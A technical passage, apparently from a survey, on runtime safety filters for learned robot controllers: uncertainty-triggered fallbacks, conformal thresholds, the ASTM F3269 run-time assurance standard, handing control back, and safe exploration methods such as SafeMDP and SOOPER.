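$$Q(z,a) \ge q_t + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) ,$$

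where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed margin. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a current margin of 5, the threshold is 0.2 if recent predictions were accurate and 2.2 if $q_t$ has risen to 2.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated Dubins car. During operation, random disturbances changed the car's speed, its steering or both. They compared ACoFi with a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1. Each run lasted about 600 steps, and the table gives averages over 16 runs.

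| Conditions | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Disturbed steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In a harder navigation task with camera images, the agent took 140 unsafe steps per 1,000 with the fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at a target miss rate of 20%. With either filter, it used the fallback policy for more than 40% of steps and reached about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

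The comparison counts a step as unsafe when the learned safety value is too low, not when a collision occurs, so it relies on the same value function that controls the filters. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft safety guarantee, has the same limitation because it bounds the long-run share of steps at which the learned value falls below its predicted lower limit. If the value function is wrong about both the current state and the next one, $Q$ and $R$ can agree and the threshold won't change.

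### Making severe violations count for more

The update also treats a scratched bumper like a serious crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They give each violation a cost $c_t$ between 0 and 1, and replace $\text{err}_t$ in the update with

$$L_t = \text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t) .$$

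With $\beta = 10$, a miss counts as 1 without a violation and as 6 with a severe violation of cost 0.5, so the controller becomes much more cautious after the severe violation than after a miss alone.

The controller only takes actions whose predicted safety margin is at least $q_t$. If a violation follows, the true margin was negative, so the prediction must have been off by more than $q_t$. Every violation is therefore also a miss. Let $F$ be the long-run frequency of violations and $J$ their average cost per step. Since the average of $L_t$ approaches $\alpha$,

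$$F + \beta J \le \alpha .$$

This implies both of the paper's bounds, $F \le \alpha$ and $J \le \alpha/\beta$. Both depend on the assumption that some action always satisfies the condition on the predicted margin. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming a reliable recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, so the guarantee depends on the fallback being reliable.

At the same target $\alpha$, the new method had fewer and milder violations than standard adaptive conformal inference on all four simulated control problems. But the extra weight makes it more cautious at any given $\alpha$, so part of the improvement might come simply from an effectively stricter target. The results for a car that has to climb out of a valley can be used to check this. Lower numbers are better in every column.

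| Method and target $\alpha$ | Task cost | Violation frequency | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10% | −2.06 | 5.98% | 0.00376 |
| Cost-aware, 50% | −2.02 | 4.85% | 0.00410 |
| Standard, 1% | −1.94 | 0.89% | 0.00023 |
| Cost-aware, 10% | −1.91 | 1.53% | 0.00079 |

The standard method with a target of 1% beats the cost-aware method with a target of 10% in all three columns. On this problem, an engineer could have got much the same benefit by lowering $\alpha$. The case for weighing severity is stronger when conditions change suddenly. In one example with an oscillating system, both methods left the permitted region after such a change. The cost-aware controller recovered after one violation, whereas the standard one had ten over the same period.

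### Comparing the prediction with the next image

In *When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, the prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the state $z_t$ inferred from the new image, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$. Adaptive conformal inference uses past errors to set a radius $q_t$ around the next prediction. The paper's safety filter treats the latent states within that radius as plausible and acts on the lowest safety value among them.

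A very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real, so offline conformal calibration caps the radius at $q_{\max}$. The filter starts with the radius at this cap, when it has recorded few errors, and adjusts it as observations arrive.

To test the filter, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a Dubins car and then added a slippery patch that raised the car's speed by half. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the patch and its surroundings. This makes sense because the ensemble's inputs resembled those in training, and only the outcome of the action had changed.

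ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. Its value function came from futures imagined in the same faulty world model, and its values indicated that the car was becoming safer as it sped towards the obstacle. The gap between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car reached the patch, and the new filter's fallback policy took over early and steered the car away. This is a single illustrated case, but it shows why a score that compares a model's outputs only with each other can miss a change in the environment.

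The second simulation had a robot arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 had failed. The researchers compared the new filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and LatentSafe, a latent filter with a fixed threshold. When the world model had only its natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate.

They then created a mismatch by halving or doubling the time between the world model's steps, or by delaying its images by two or four steps. The new filter kept the highest success rate and failed far less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but left many episodes unfinished, because it often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and called the fallback policy repeatedly until the arm stalled. Which filter is preferable depends on how bad a delay is compared with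 a broken vase.

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded actions from 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions. They did this with each of four filters, for a total of 480 test runs.

| Condition | Effect on runs that would have failed |
|---|---|
| As in training | All four filters rescued many |
| Sudden, forceful throw | The new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, LatentSafe and ACoFi very few |
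| Images delayed by ten steps | The new filter rescued twice as many as the best of the others |

The robot ran at 15 steps per second, so the delay was two thirds of a second. UNISafe flagged the forceful throw as unfamiliar, but its disagreement stayed low with delayed images, which looked normal on their own. The number of replays limits the precision of these results. If a filter rescued 10 runs out of 20, the 95% interval for its true rescue rate would run from 30% to 70%. As in the Jenga test, the robot replayed fixed actions, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation.

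Searching for the worst latent state raised the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. The robot had 67 milliseconds available.

### What an observed error cannot reveal

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the filter's radius. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ for a new run, the share of such steps is at most

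$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T} ,$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the two error rates used to calibrate the cap. With the settings for the tomato task, the bound for a ten-second run is 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the filter than the theorem.

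Even a reliable radius doesn't guarantee safety. The filter uses the lowest safety value among nearby latent states, which doesn't help if the value function overestimates all of them. It also can't detect the hairline crack if the encoder leaves it out, because both the predicted and the inferred state will lack it. And a large error doesn't always come from a gap in the model's knowledge. In the tomato task, the error also spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, which is closer to chance.

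The signal also comes only after a prediction has failed. This is acceptable on a slippery patch some distance from an obstacle, but not when the first surprising observation is a glass breaking. Even a gate that detects danger can react too late. In a cart-and-pole test in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), every mistake occurred after the safety policy had taken over.

The fallback policy can undermine the calibration. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require exchangeability, but the cap on the radius does, because engineers set it from earlier runs. If those runs contain no recovery movements, the fallback policy may take the robot into states where the world model's errors are larger than the cap allows. The theorem then no longer applies while the robot is trying to get out of danger. It would help to collect the calibration data with the fallback policy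 already in use, as Sinha and colleagues did.

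## What takes over, and how control is handed back

An alarm prevents a violation only if the policy that takes over can still avoid it. In most of the tasks on which Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

### Five kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verified controller with an invariant set | An accurate model, disturbances within known limits, and a start from which it can reach the set | Outside that region, or after the dynamics have changed |
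| Controller that optimises at every step | An accurate model, a plan that satisfies the constraints, and enough time to find it | When no such plan exists or the search takes too long |
| Recovery policy learned from demonstrations | States similar to the demonstrated ones | In unfamiliar states |
| Stop | Enough room to stop, and a stopped state that stays safe | In mid-air, on a level crossing |
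| Human | A person who is available, alert and well informed | When the person reacts too late or several robots need help at once |

A verified controller offers the strongest guarantee, but often only in a small part of the state space. An optimisation-based controller, like the one that takes over Zhang's power network, can cover more because it computes a new plan for each state, but it may not finish in time. A learned recovery policy such as SEVI's needs no model of the dynamics, but it can be as unreliable in unfamiliar states as the task policy it replaces. A gate usually tests only the task policy's action, so it may hand control to a recovery policy that is no more reliable.

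### Switching early enough

A vehicle with speed $v$, braking deceleration $a$ and a detection delay $t$ needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 6 m/s², it needs 33 m for braking, and a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 4 m. The uncertainty estimate therefore has to cross its threshold at least 37 m before the hazard. If it does so only 30 m before, the vehicle will still be moving at 9.4 m/s when it gets there. An engineer who can't obtain an earlier warning can limit the speed instead. At 17.8 m/s, 30 m is just enough.

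Detection rates can hide this problem because they may count an alarm as a success even if it comes too late for the fallback. A delay of one second, about the average for the surgical failure detector of Huang and colleagues, would add 20 m to the vehicle's stopping distance. Human fallbacks also take time to react, and a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels 40 m before starting to brake.

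### What "pre-verified" means for aircraft

In aviation, this arrangement is called run-time assurance and has a published standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers aircraft that contain a function, such as a neural network, without the usual certification evidence. A monitor watches the aircraft or the function and, when necessary, switches to a fallback, termed a "recovery function" in the standard. The standard is mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to piloted ones. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

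In the standard, a component is "assured" if there is enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour, which a safety assessment determines. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues), a paper on the draft of this edition by members of its working group, explains that the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the same level that the function they supervise would otherwise have needed. If a safety-critical autopilot would have required level A, its fallback requires level A. The fallback may perform less well than the autopilot, but it has to be safe wherever the autopilot operates.

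A pre-verified fallback therefore comes with evidence for a stated range of conditions. Let $D_{F_i}$ be the operating points at which fallback $i$ has evidence that it keeps the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ those at which monitor $j$ has evidence that it detects misbehaviour. The system covers

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big) .$$

Suppose the evidence that a drone's emergency landing works covers only winds up to 12 m/s, and the evidence that its monitor works covers only daylight. The designer may then use the learned controller only by day and in winds up to 12 m/s. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a designer can deal with a gap in coverage either by developing another monitor or fallback, or by forbidding operation in the uncovered conditions.

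The requirement for the monitor is hard to meet with epistemic uncertainty because engineers would have to show in advance where an ensemble's disagreement reveals misbehaviour. In Cao and Bansal's example of a slippery patch, the disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

ASTM also requires two boundaries. The outer boundary marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. Crossing the inner boundary triggers the fallback. Designers must place the inner boundary so that the fallback can keep the aircraft within the outer one, allowing for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. For the braking vehicle, the hazard is the outer boundary, and the inner boundary lies at least 37 m in front of it.

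In one of the standard's examples, the pilot is the component without assurance. A ground-collision avoidance system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, when an autopilot takes over and performs a recovery manoeuvre. The US Air Force uses such a system on its F-16s.

A human can also be the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one design in which a learning autopilot falls back first to an assured controller and then to the pilot. In another, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which keeps it from flying over populated places. Ending the flight may destroy the aircraft, so whether it is a safe fallback depends on what the constraint protects.

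### When the fallback is out of its depth too

The conditions that trigger the gate can also disable the fallback. Ice can trigger the gate when the policy was trained on dry roads, and it also reduces braking. If the deceleration falls from 6 to 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 204 m to stop from 20 m/s, so an alarm at 37 m is far too late. A fallback that relies on the same camera as the task policy may fail in the same rain. The task policy can also take the robot into states that never occurred in the fallback's training or testing.

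In 2023, Sinha and colleagues designed fallback-safe model predictive control for robots whose learned vision systems may fail. Their example is a delivery drone that uses a camera to navigate a city. If the vision fails, an immediate landing might put the drone in a tree or on a road. The controller therefore makes sure in advance that a safe fallback remains available.

It needs a recovery set $X_R$, a group of safe states in which a simple policy $\pi_R$ can keep the system without the camera. Let $g(x)$ be the measurements that remain reliable in state $x$, such as speed, and let $f$ give the next state after an action and a disturbance $w$. The requirement is

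$$f\big(x,\, \pi_R(g(x)),\, w\big) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and every possible } w .$$

The policy "no thrust" meets this requirement for a drone that has landed in a field, because the drone can stay where it is without an obstacle detector.

At each step, the controller looks for two plans that begin with the same action. One pursues the task. The other is a fallback that leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable measurements. The fallback must stay within the constraints for every permitted disturbance and every vision error up to a chosen limit. The drone carries out the shared first action. If the alarm sounds at the next step, it continues with the fallback plan, which it computed while its position estimate was still good.

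Raising the limit on vision errors triggers the fallback less often but makes the drone more cautious in normal flight, because the fallback plan must allow for larger errors and the task plan has to begin with the same action as the fallback plan.

In one simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only after it had found a plan for reaching a site on the far side. A comparison controller worked out its fallback only after the drone's vision had failed. By then the drone could no longer reach a safe site, so it was forced down in the strip.

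Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on the taxiing aircraft for which they had calibrated their alarm. The vision network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test runs included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a standstill, which requires knowing only the aircraft's speed. With the allowed rate of missed alarms set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. Most of the other switches were triggered by real vision errors that would have done no harm.

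The proof assumes known dynamics, limited disturbances and a fallback measurement that is always accurate. It therefore covers a camera that fails in the rain, but not brakes that perform worse on ice than the model allows. The method also never returns control after an alarm.

### SAFE-CHEM: disagreement about the action

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based controller as the fallback for a robot that handles glassware in a chemistry laboratory. The task policy is an ensemble of up to 15 networks that imitate human demonstrations, and the robot carries out their average action. The trigger is the variance of the networks' proposed actions, which measures uncertainty about what to do, not about whether the constraint will hold.

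Jones and colleagues set a variance threshold for each of seven action components from successful runs, for example at the 90th percentile. A component is flagged if its variance exceeds the threshold at least eight times within a window of nine or ten steps. The fallback takes over when more than two components have been flagged. At 50 decisions per second, the window delays the switch by about 0.15 seconds.

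The delay reduces false alarms. Jones and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 0.67 on all three tasks when a single high value triggered a flag, and rose to between 0.87 and 0.91 when eight were required. A detector that flags every run would also score 0.67 if half the runs failed.

The fallback is a rule-based controller that goes through each task in fixed phases and is slower than the learned policy. With ten networks and the best of three thresholds for each task, adding the fallback raised the success rate from 93% to 99% for lifting an object, from 69% to 97% for moving it to another instrument, and from 55% to 67% for inserting a vial into a rack. The comparison doesn't include the rule-based controller on its own, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from switching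 at the right moments and how much from using a more reliable controller more often.

Switching to the fallback had a mixed effect on safety. A run counted as a safety violation if the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In the lifting task, the ensemble of ten had no violations without the fallback. Most of its failures were time-outs, because the robot never started to grasp. With switching, the fallback sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object over. In the insertion task, switching didn't reduce the violation rate, and 23% to 35% of runs still ended in a violation, depending on the ensemble size and the threshold.

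Some of these failures never triggered the switch to the fallback. A vial could sit slightly wrong in the rack while the variance stayed below the threshold, which can happen when the networks all output the same imprecise movement. In other cases, the robot released the vial at an angle, it toppled out of the rack, and the fallback had no way to pick it up again. Jones and colleagues suggest adding force sensors, which might reveal a bad fit before the robot lets go.

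### Handing control back

A gate with a single threshold can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the threshold is 0.45, the estimated uncertainty varies around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gate checks the estimate ten times a second. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, half of the checks will change the controller on average, or five a second.

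Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback, reduces this switching. If the fallback still takes control at 0.45 but hands it back only below 0.35, control will switch once every 2.3 seconds on average. Lowering the threshold for leaving is safer than raising the one for entering, because it doesn't delay the takeover.

A minimum holding time also limits switching by keeping the fallback in control for a set period after each alarm. It should apply only to the fallback, since a minimum time for the task policy would block necessary switches to the fallback. ASTM recommends preventing frequent switching but sets no holding time. It requires that a switch cause no harmful transients, such as a sudden jerk of the controls, and that the monitor be able to return control. ASTM also notes that returning control may be impossible or undesirable in some cases.

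When to return control depends on the state as well as the time. Suppose the braking vehicle gets its alarm 37.3 m before the hazard, and the gate returns control when the speed has dropped to 10 m/s, which leaves the vehicle 8.3 m from the hazard. If a second alarm is then needed, the vehicle travels 2 m during the detection delay and needs another 8.3 m to brake, so it hits the hazard. The gate should therefore return control only in states from which the fallback could succeed again, with the delay included. The ground-collision system similarly waits until the aircraft's direction of travel is clear of nearby terrain.

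### Limits on human attention

When the fallback is a person, every switch also costs attention. Limiting this cost is a central problem in interactive imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy a person who takes over from time to time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I) ,$$

where $C$ is the expected number of times the person takes over in an episode, $I$ the expected number of actions each time, and $L$ the time lost in switching, measured in steps.

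LazyDAgger, an earlier algorithm by several of the same researchers, reduces $C$ through hysteresis. It builds on SafeDAgger, which asks for help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's, and it makes the condition for returning control stricter. ThriftyDAgger keeps this asymmetry but changes the tests. The person takes over if

$$\text{novelty} > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \text{risk} > \beta_h .$$

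Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies. Risk is one minus the estimated discounted probability of completing the task, so it measures task failure rather than violation of a separate constraint. The robot regains control only if its proposed action is close to the person's action and its risk is below a lower threshold, $\beta_r$.

The thresholds depend on how often the person is willing to step in. If that is 1% of time steps, $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ are the values that 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. The threshold $\beta_r$ is the median risk of those states, and the person stays in control until the risk falls below it. Setting the thresholds this way limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how many dangerous states it passes through alone. A safety-critical system would have to set the thresholds from the acceptable risk and then find enough people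 to answer its requests.

Hoque and colleagues compared the algorithms on a simulated robot that places a ring over a peg. The table gives averages per successful training episode and the trained robot's success rate without help.

| Algorithm | Times the person took over | Human actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
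| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger asked for help least often but kept the person busy longest. Its burden under the formula for $B$ was lower than SafeDAgger's only if each switch counted as more than about 8 steps, and lower than LazyDAgger's only if each switch counted as more than about 52. Episodes lasted at most 175 steps. The robot did learn more from the longer demonstrations.

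Reducing requests for help can also reduce the success rate. In tests where people could still help the trained robots, SafeDAgger made 4.0 requests per episode and succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while LazyDAgger made 1.7 and succeeded in 11. ThriftyDAgger made 1.4 and succeeded in all 20, so the timing of requests mattered more than their number. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 runs without its novelty test and in 18 without its risk test.

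In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Over 350 steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also found the most matching pairs in the game with ThriftyDAgger. When participants had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, even though participants had no game to play.

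Robots that needed help at the same time had to queue. Waiting is harmless for a robot holding a ring in its gripper, but a vehicle in traffic would need another fallback until the person was free. The problem grows with fleet size. If each robot independently needs help 10% of the time, then when one robot calls for help, the chance that at least one other also needs it is 19% in a fleet of three and 86% in a fleet of twenty.

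### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Another way to hand back control is to allow it only a limited number of times. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use this idea to combine a trained policy with a fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the reward critic from training, whose output $\hat v(s)$ estimates how much reward the trained policy will earn from state $s$. It also stores a reference value $v^\dagger$, which starts at the critic's first estimate. Outside the goal, the trained policy acts if

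$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu ,$$

and $v^\dagger$ then rises to $\hat v(s_t)$. If the condition fails, the wrapper may still choose the trained policy at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

The critic's output has an upper limit, so it can exceed the reference value by $\nu$ only a finite number of times. The expected number of random exceptions is also finite. Eventually, only the fallback acts, starting from whatever state the system is in by then. If the fallback reaches the goal with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every starting state, the combination does too.

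"Sooner or later" can mean after the episode has ended. In the pendulum task, $\nu$ is 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is 0. If the first estimate were −100, the condition could hold about 6,450 times, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The most permissive setting also allows up to about 1,900 random exceptions on average. With a poorly trained policy in that setting, the pendulum reached its goal in 2% of episodes, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

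The guarantee also doesn't cover constraints. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents constraint violations, so a system could break a constraint on the way to its goal.

The table shows results for well-trained policies in the most cautious setting, which has no random exceptions. The first three result columns give the average reward and the share of episodes that reached the goal.

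| Task | Fallback alone | Trained policy alone | Wrapper | Actions from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373, 100% | −341, 77% | −215, 100% | 88.3% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763, 100% | −625, 92% | −665, 100% | 89.5% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660, 100% | −539, 100% | −560, 100% | 87.9% |

In a fourth task, where a mobile robot can collect a treasure on its way, the fallback chose 69.8% of the actions. In all four tasks, adding the trained policy raised the reward above the fallback's, even though the trained policy chose only about 10% to 30% of the actions. On the pendulum, the two policies together earned more reward than either did alone.

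The rule doesn't account for epistemic uncertainty because it uses a single critic's value estimate with no measure of how much data supports it. An overoptimistic estimate in an unfamiliar state can therefore give control to the trained policy. The limit on how many times control can be handed back protects the system's ability to reach the goal eventually, but it doesn't prevent poor performance on the way. With a poorly trained policy for the underwater vehicle, the fallback still supplied 88.8% of the actions and every run reached the goal, but the average reward was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

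## Learning while the gate is active

A gate that blocks unfamiliar actions also keeps the learner from collecting the data that would make them familiar. In the earlier Gaussian process, with a length-scale of 1 and a single recorded example, the standard deviation is 0.69 at a distance of 0.8 from the example. A gate that allows at most 0.4 blocks that point, and a hundred more recordings at the original point would leave its standard deviation at 0.69. One recording at a distance of 0.4, which the gate just allows, would lower it to 0.27. The learner therefore has to visit the edge of the region the gate allows, but the task reward gives a policy no incentive to go there if it already earns enough in the middle.

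*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety filters in general can keep the learner safe while its exploration becomes arbitrarily bad, so nothing guarantees that the learner finds the best safe policy. Research on safe exploration tries to provide that guarantee.

### Growing a safe set from a known seed

SafeOpt, a 2015 method by Sui and colleagues, searches for the best setting of a system, such as the parameters of a drone's controller, without trying an unsafe one. It starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe and works outwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the idea to agents that have to travel from one state to the next.

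Their method, SafeMDP, gives every state $s$ an unknown safety value that must be at least $h$. A Gaussian process estimates this value with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and the lower confidence bound is

$$l(s) = \mu(s) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s) .$$

The simplest rule counts a state as safe if $l(s) \ge h$. The version in the proof uses an explicit limit $L$ on how fast the safety value can change with distance. A new state $s$ joins the safe set if some state $s'$ already in the set satisfies

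$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. Suppose points A, B and C lie one metre apart on a line, $h$ is 0, $L$ is 2 per metre, and A is the seed.

| Measurement | Estimate | Lower bound | Guaranteed value at the next point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 at B | B is safe |
| At B | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 at C | C stays closed |
| At B again | 2.15 ± 0.10 | 2.05 | 0.05 at C | C is safe |

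Measurements at A alone could not have opened C, because the guarantee at C was only $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$. If B's true value were below 2, no number of measurements at B would open C either. Even if C were safe, it would stay closed permanently unless the agent could approach it from another side.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper that uses the same rule, proves by induction that the rule is safe. The seed is safe by assumption. If every state in the set so far is safe and all the confidence bounds are valid, the true value at a new state is at least $l(s') - L\,d(s,s')$, which is at least $h$.

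Everything rests on the assumptions. The seed must really be safe, and $L$ must be large enough. If the safety value could change by 3 per metre in the example, the guarantee at C would be −0.95. The confidence bounds must also hold at every state and at every time. For a failure probability of at most $\delta$, Turchetta and colleagues set

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta) ,$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the bound after 100 measurements at $\delta = 5\%$ would lie more than 360 standard deviations below the mean. An agent this careful would hardly move.

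In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed $\beta$ at 2, which puts the bound 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. If errors are normally distributed, the true value lies below the bound about 8% of the time. They offset some of this risk by limiting slopes to 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30. They also tuned the Gaussian process for both safety and useful exploration, which is harder on unmapped terrain.

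### Edges and return paths

SafeMDP deliberately explores the boundary of the safe set, whether or not the task leads the agent there. It looks for expanders, which are safe states where a favourable measurement would add at least one new state to the safe set, and visits the one with the widest confidence interval. It also requires a safe path to each new state and a safe path back, because a state can satisfy the constraint but have no safe way out.

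The test used a map of a real area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move. A version without expanders was also safe but explored only a small part of that area. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and versions that ignored the slope limit or moved at random attempted unsafe climbs.

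### The same number with opposite signs

SafeMDP keeps a state out of the safe set when its uncertainty is high, but within the set it treats high uncertainty as a reason to visit a state. Zhang's power-grid controller uses epistemic uncertainty as a curiosity signal in training and as the fallback trigger in deployment, whereas a robot that learns on real hardware needs both uses at the same time.

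Suppose it can choose among three actions. The table shows what happens if it adds or subtracts five times the uncertainty.

| Action | Expected reward | Uncertainty | With bonus | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

With the bonus alone, the robot picks C, about which it knows almost nothing. With the penalty alone, it picks A and learns little. If a gate first removes every action with uncertainty above 0.45 and the bonus then ranks the rest, the robot picks B. Once training ends, engineers can drop the bonus and keep the gate.

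The bonus, like the gate, depends on well-calibrated uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low where the learner is wrong, the bonus doesn't encourage it to explore there. If the estimate also includes randomness in the environment, it stays high in noisy states however much data the learner collects, so the learner keeps returning to them.

### Safe sets of policies

When the dynamics are unknown, a state is hard to judge separately from the policy that acts in it. ActSafe therefore builds a safe set of policies. It computes a policy's highest expected cost $P(\pi)$ under any model that is still plausible, and admits a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ in the set satisfies

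$$P(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d ,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $D$ measures how much the difference in actions could change the cost. For a number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy should pass through the most uncertain states. Then it switches to maximising reward.

The distance $D$ is very strict. With 100 steps per episode, costs between 0 and 1 per step, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and both smoothness constants equal to 1, a policy that differs by only 0.01 in every action has a distance of about 1,000, while the highest possible cost for an episode is 100. As and colleagues also describe a practical variant for camera images that replaces the Gaussian process with a learned world model.

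*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes a similar division. The executed policy must be safe under every plausible model, but the plan to reach informative states needs to work under only one of them. Even if the plan fails, the learner gains information.

### SOOPER: a fallback that shapes the training

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the safe set with a fallback policy. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy $\hat\pi$ that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old data. The task policy's action $a$ goes ahead only if

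$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s,a) < d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q$ is the expected cost of taking $a$ and then following $\hat\pi$, plus a penalty for the model's epistemic uncertainty at every step. Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has incurred a cost of 4, taking $a$ and then following the fallback is expected to add 3, and the penalty is 5, all after discounting. The total is 12, so the fallback acts. If new data cut the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the same action goes ahead.

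The task policy trains on trajectories simulated by the world model, where unsafe actions do no harm. Each trajectory ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 40 and a route that never triggers it would earn 60, the policy learns the second route. The policy also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so a single objective rewards task performance, exploration and growth of the safe set.

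Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the fallback triggers less often as uncertainty shrinks. ActSafe has no such bound, since its reward during exploration can be arbitrarily low. Both proofs assume a calibrated model and a fallback that is safe from the start. The safety guarantee limits the expected cost rather than the probability of a violation, and the paper leaves constraints on particular states to future work.

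The theorem also requires a very large penalty. With a discount of 0.99, four state variables, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a confidence width of 2 and the remaining constants equal to 1, the penalty's weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step would add 59 to a cost that can't exceed 100. With a penalty this large, the fallback would rarely hand over control, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They measure uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks.

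SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the fallback came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also trained on a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions a second to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it met the constraint throughout and ended with about twice the fallback's reward.

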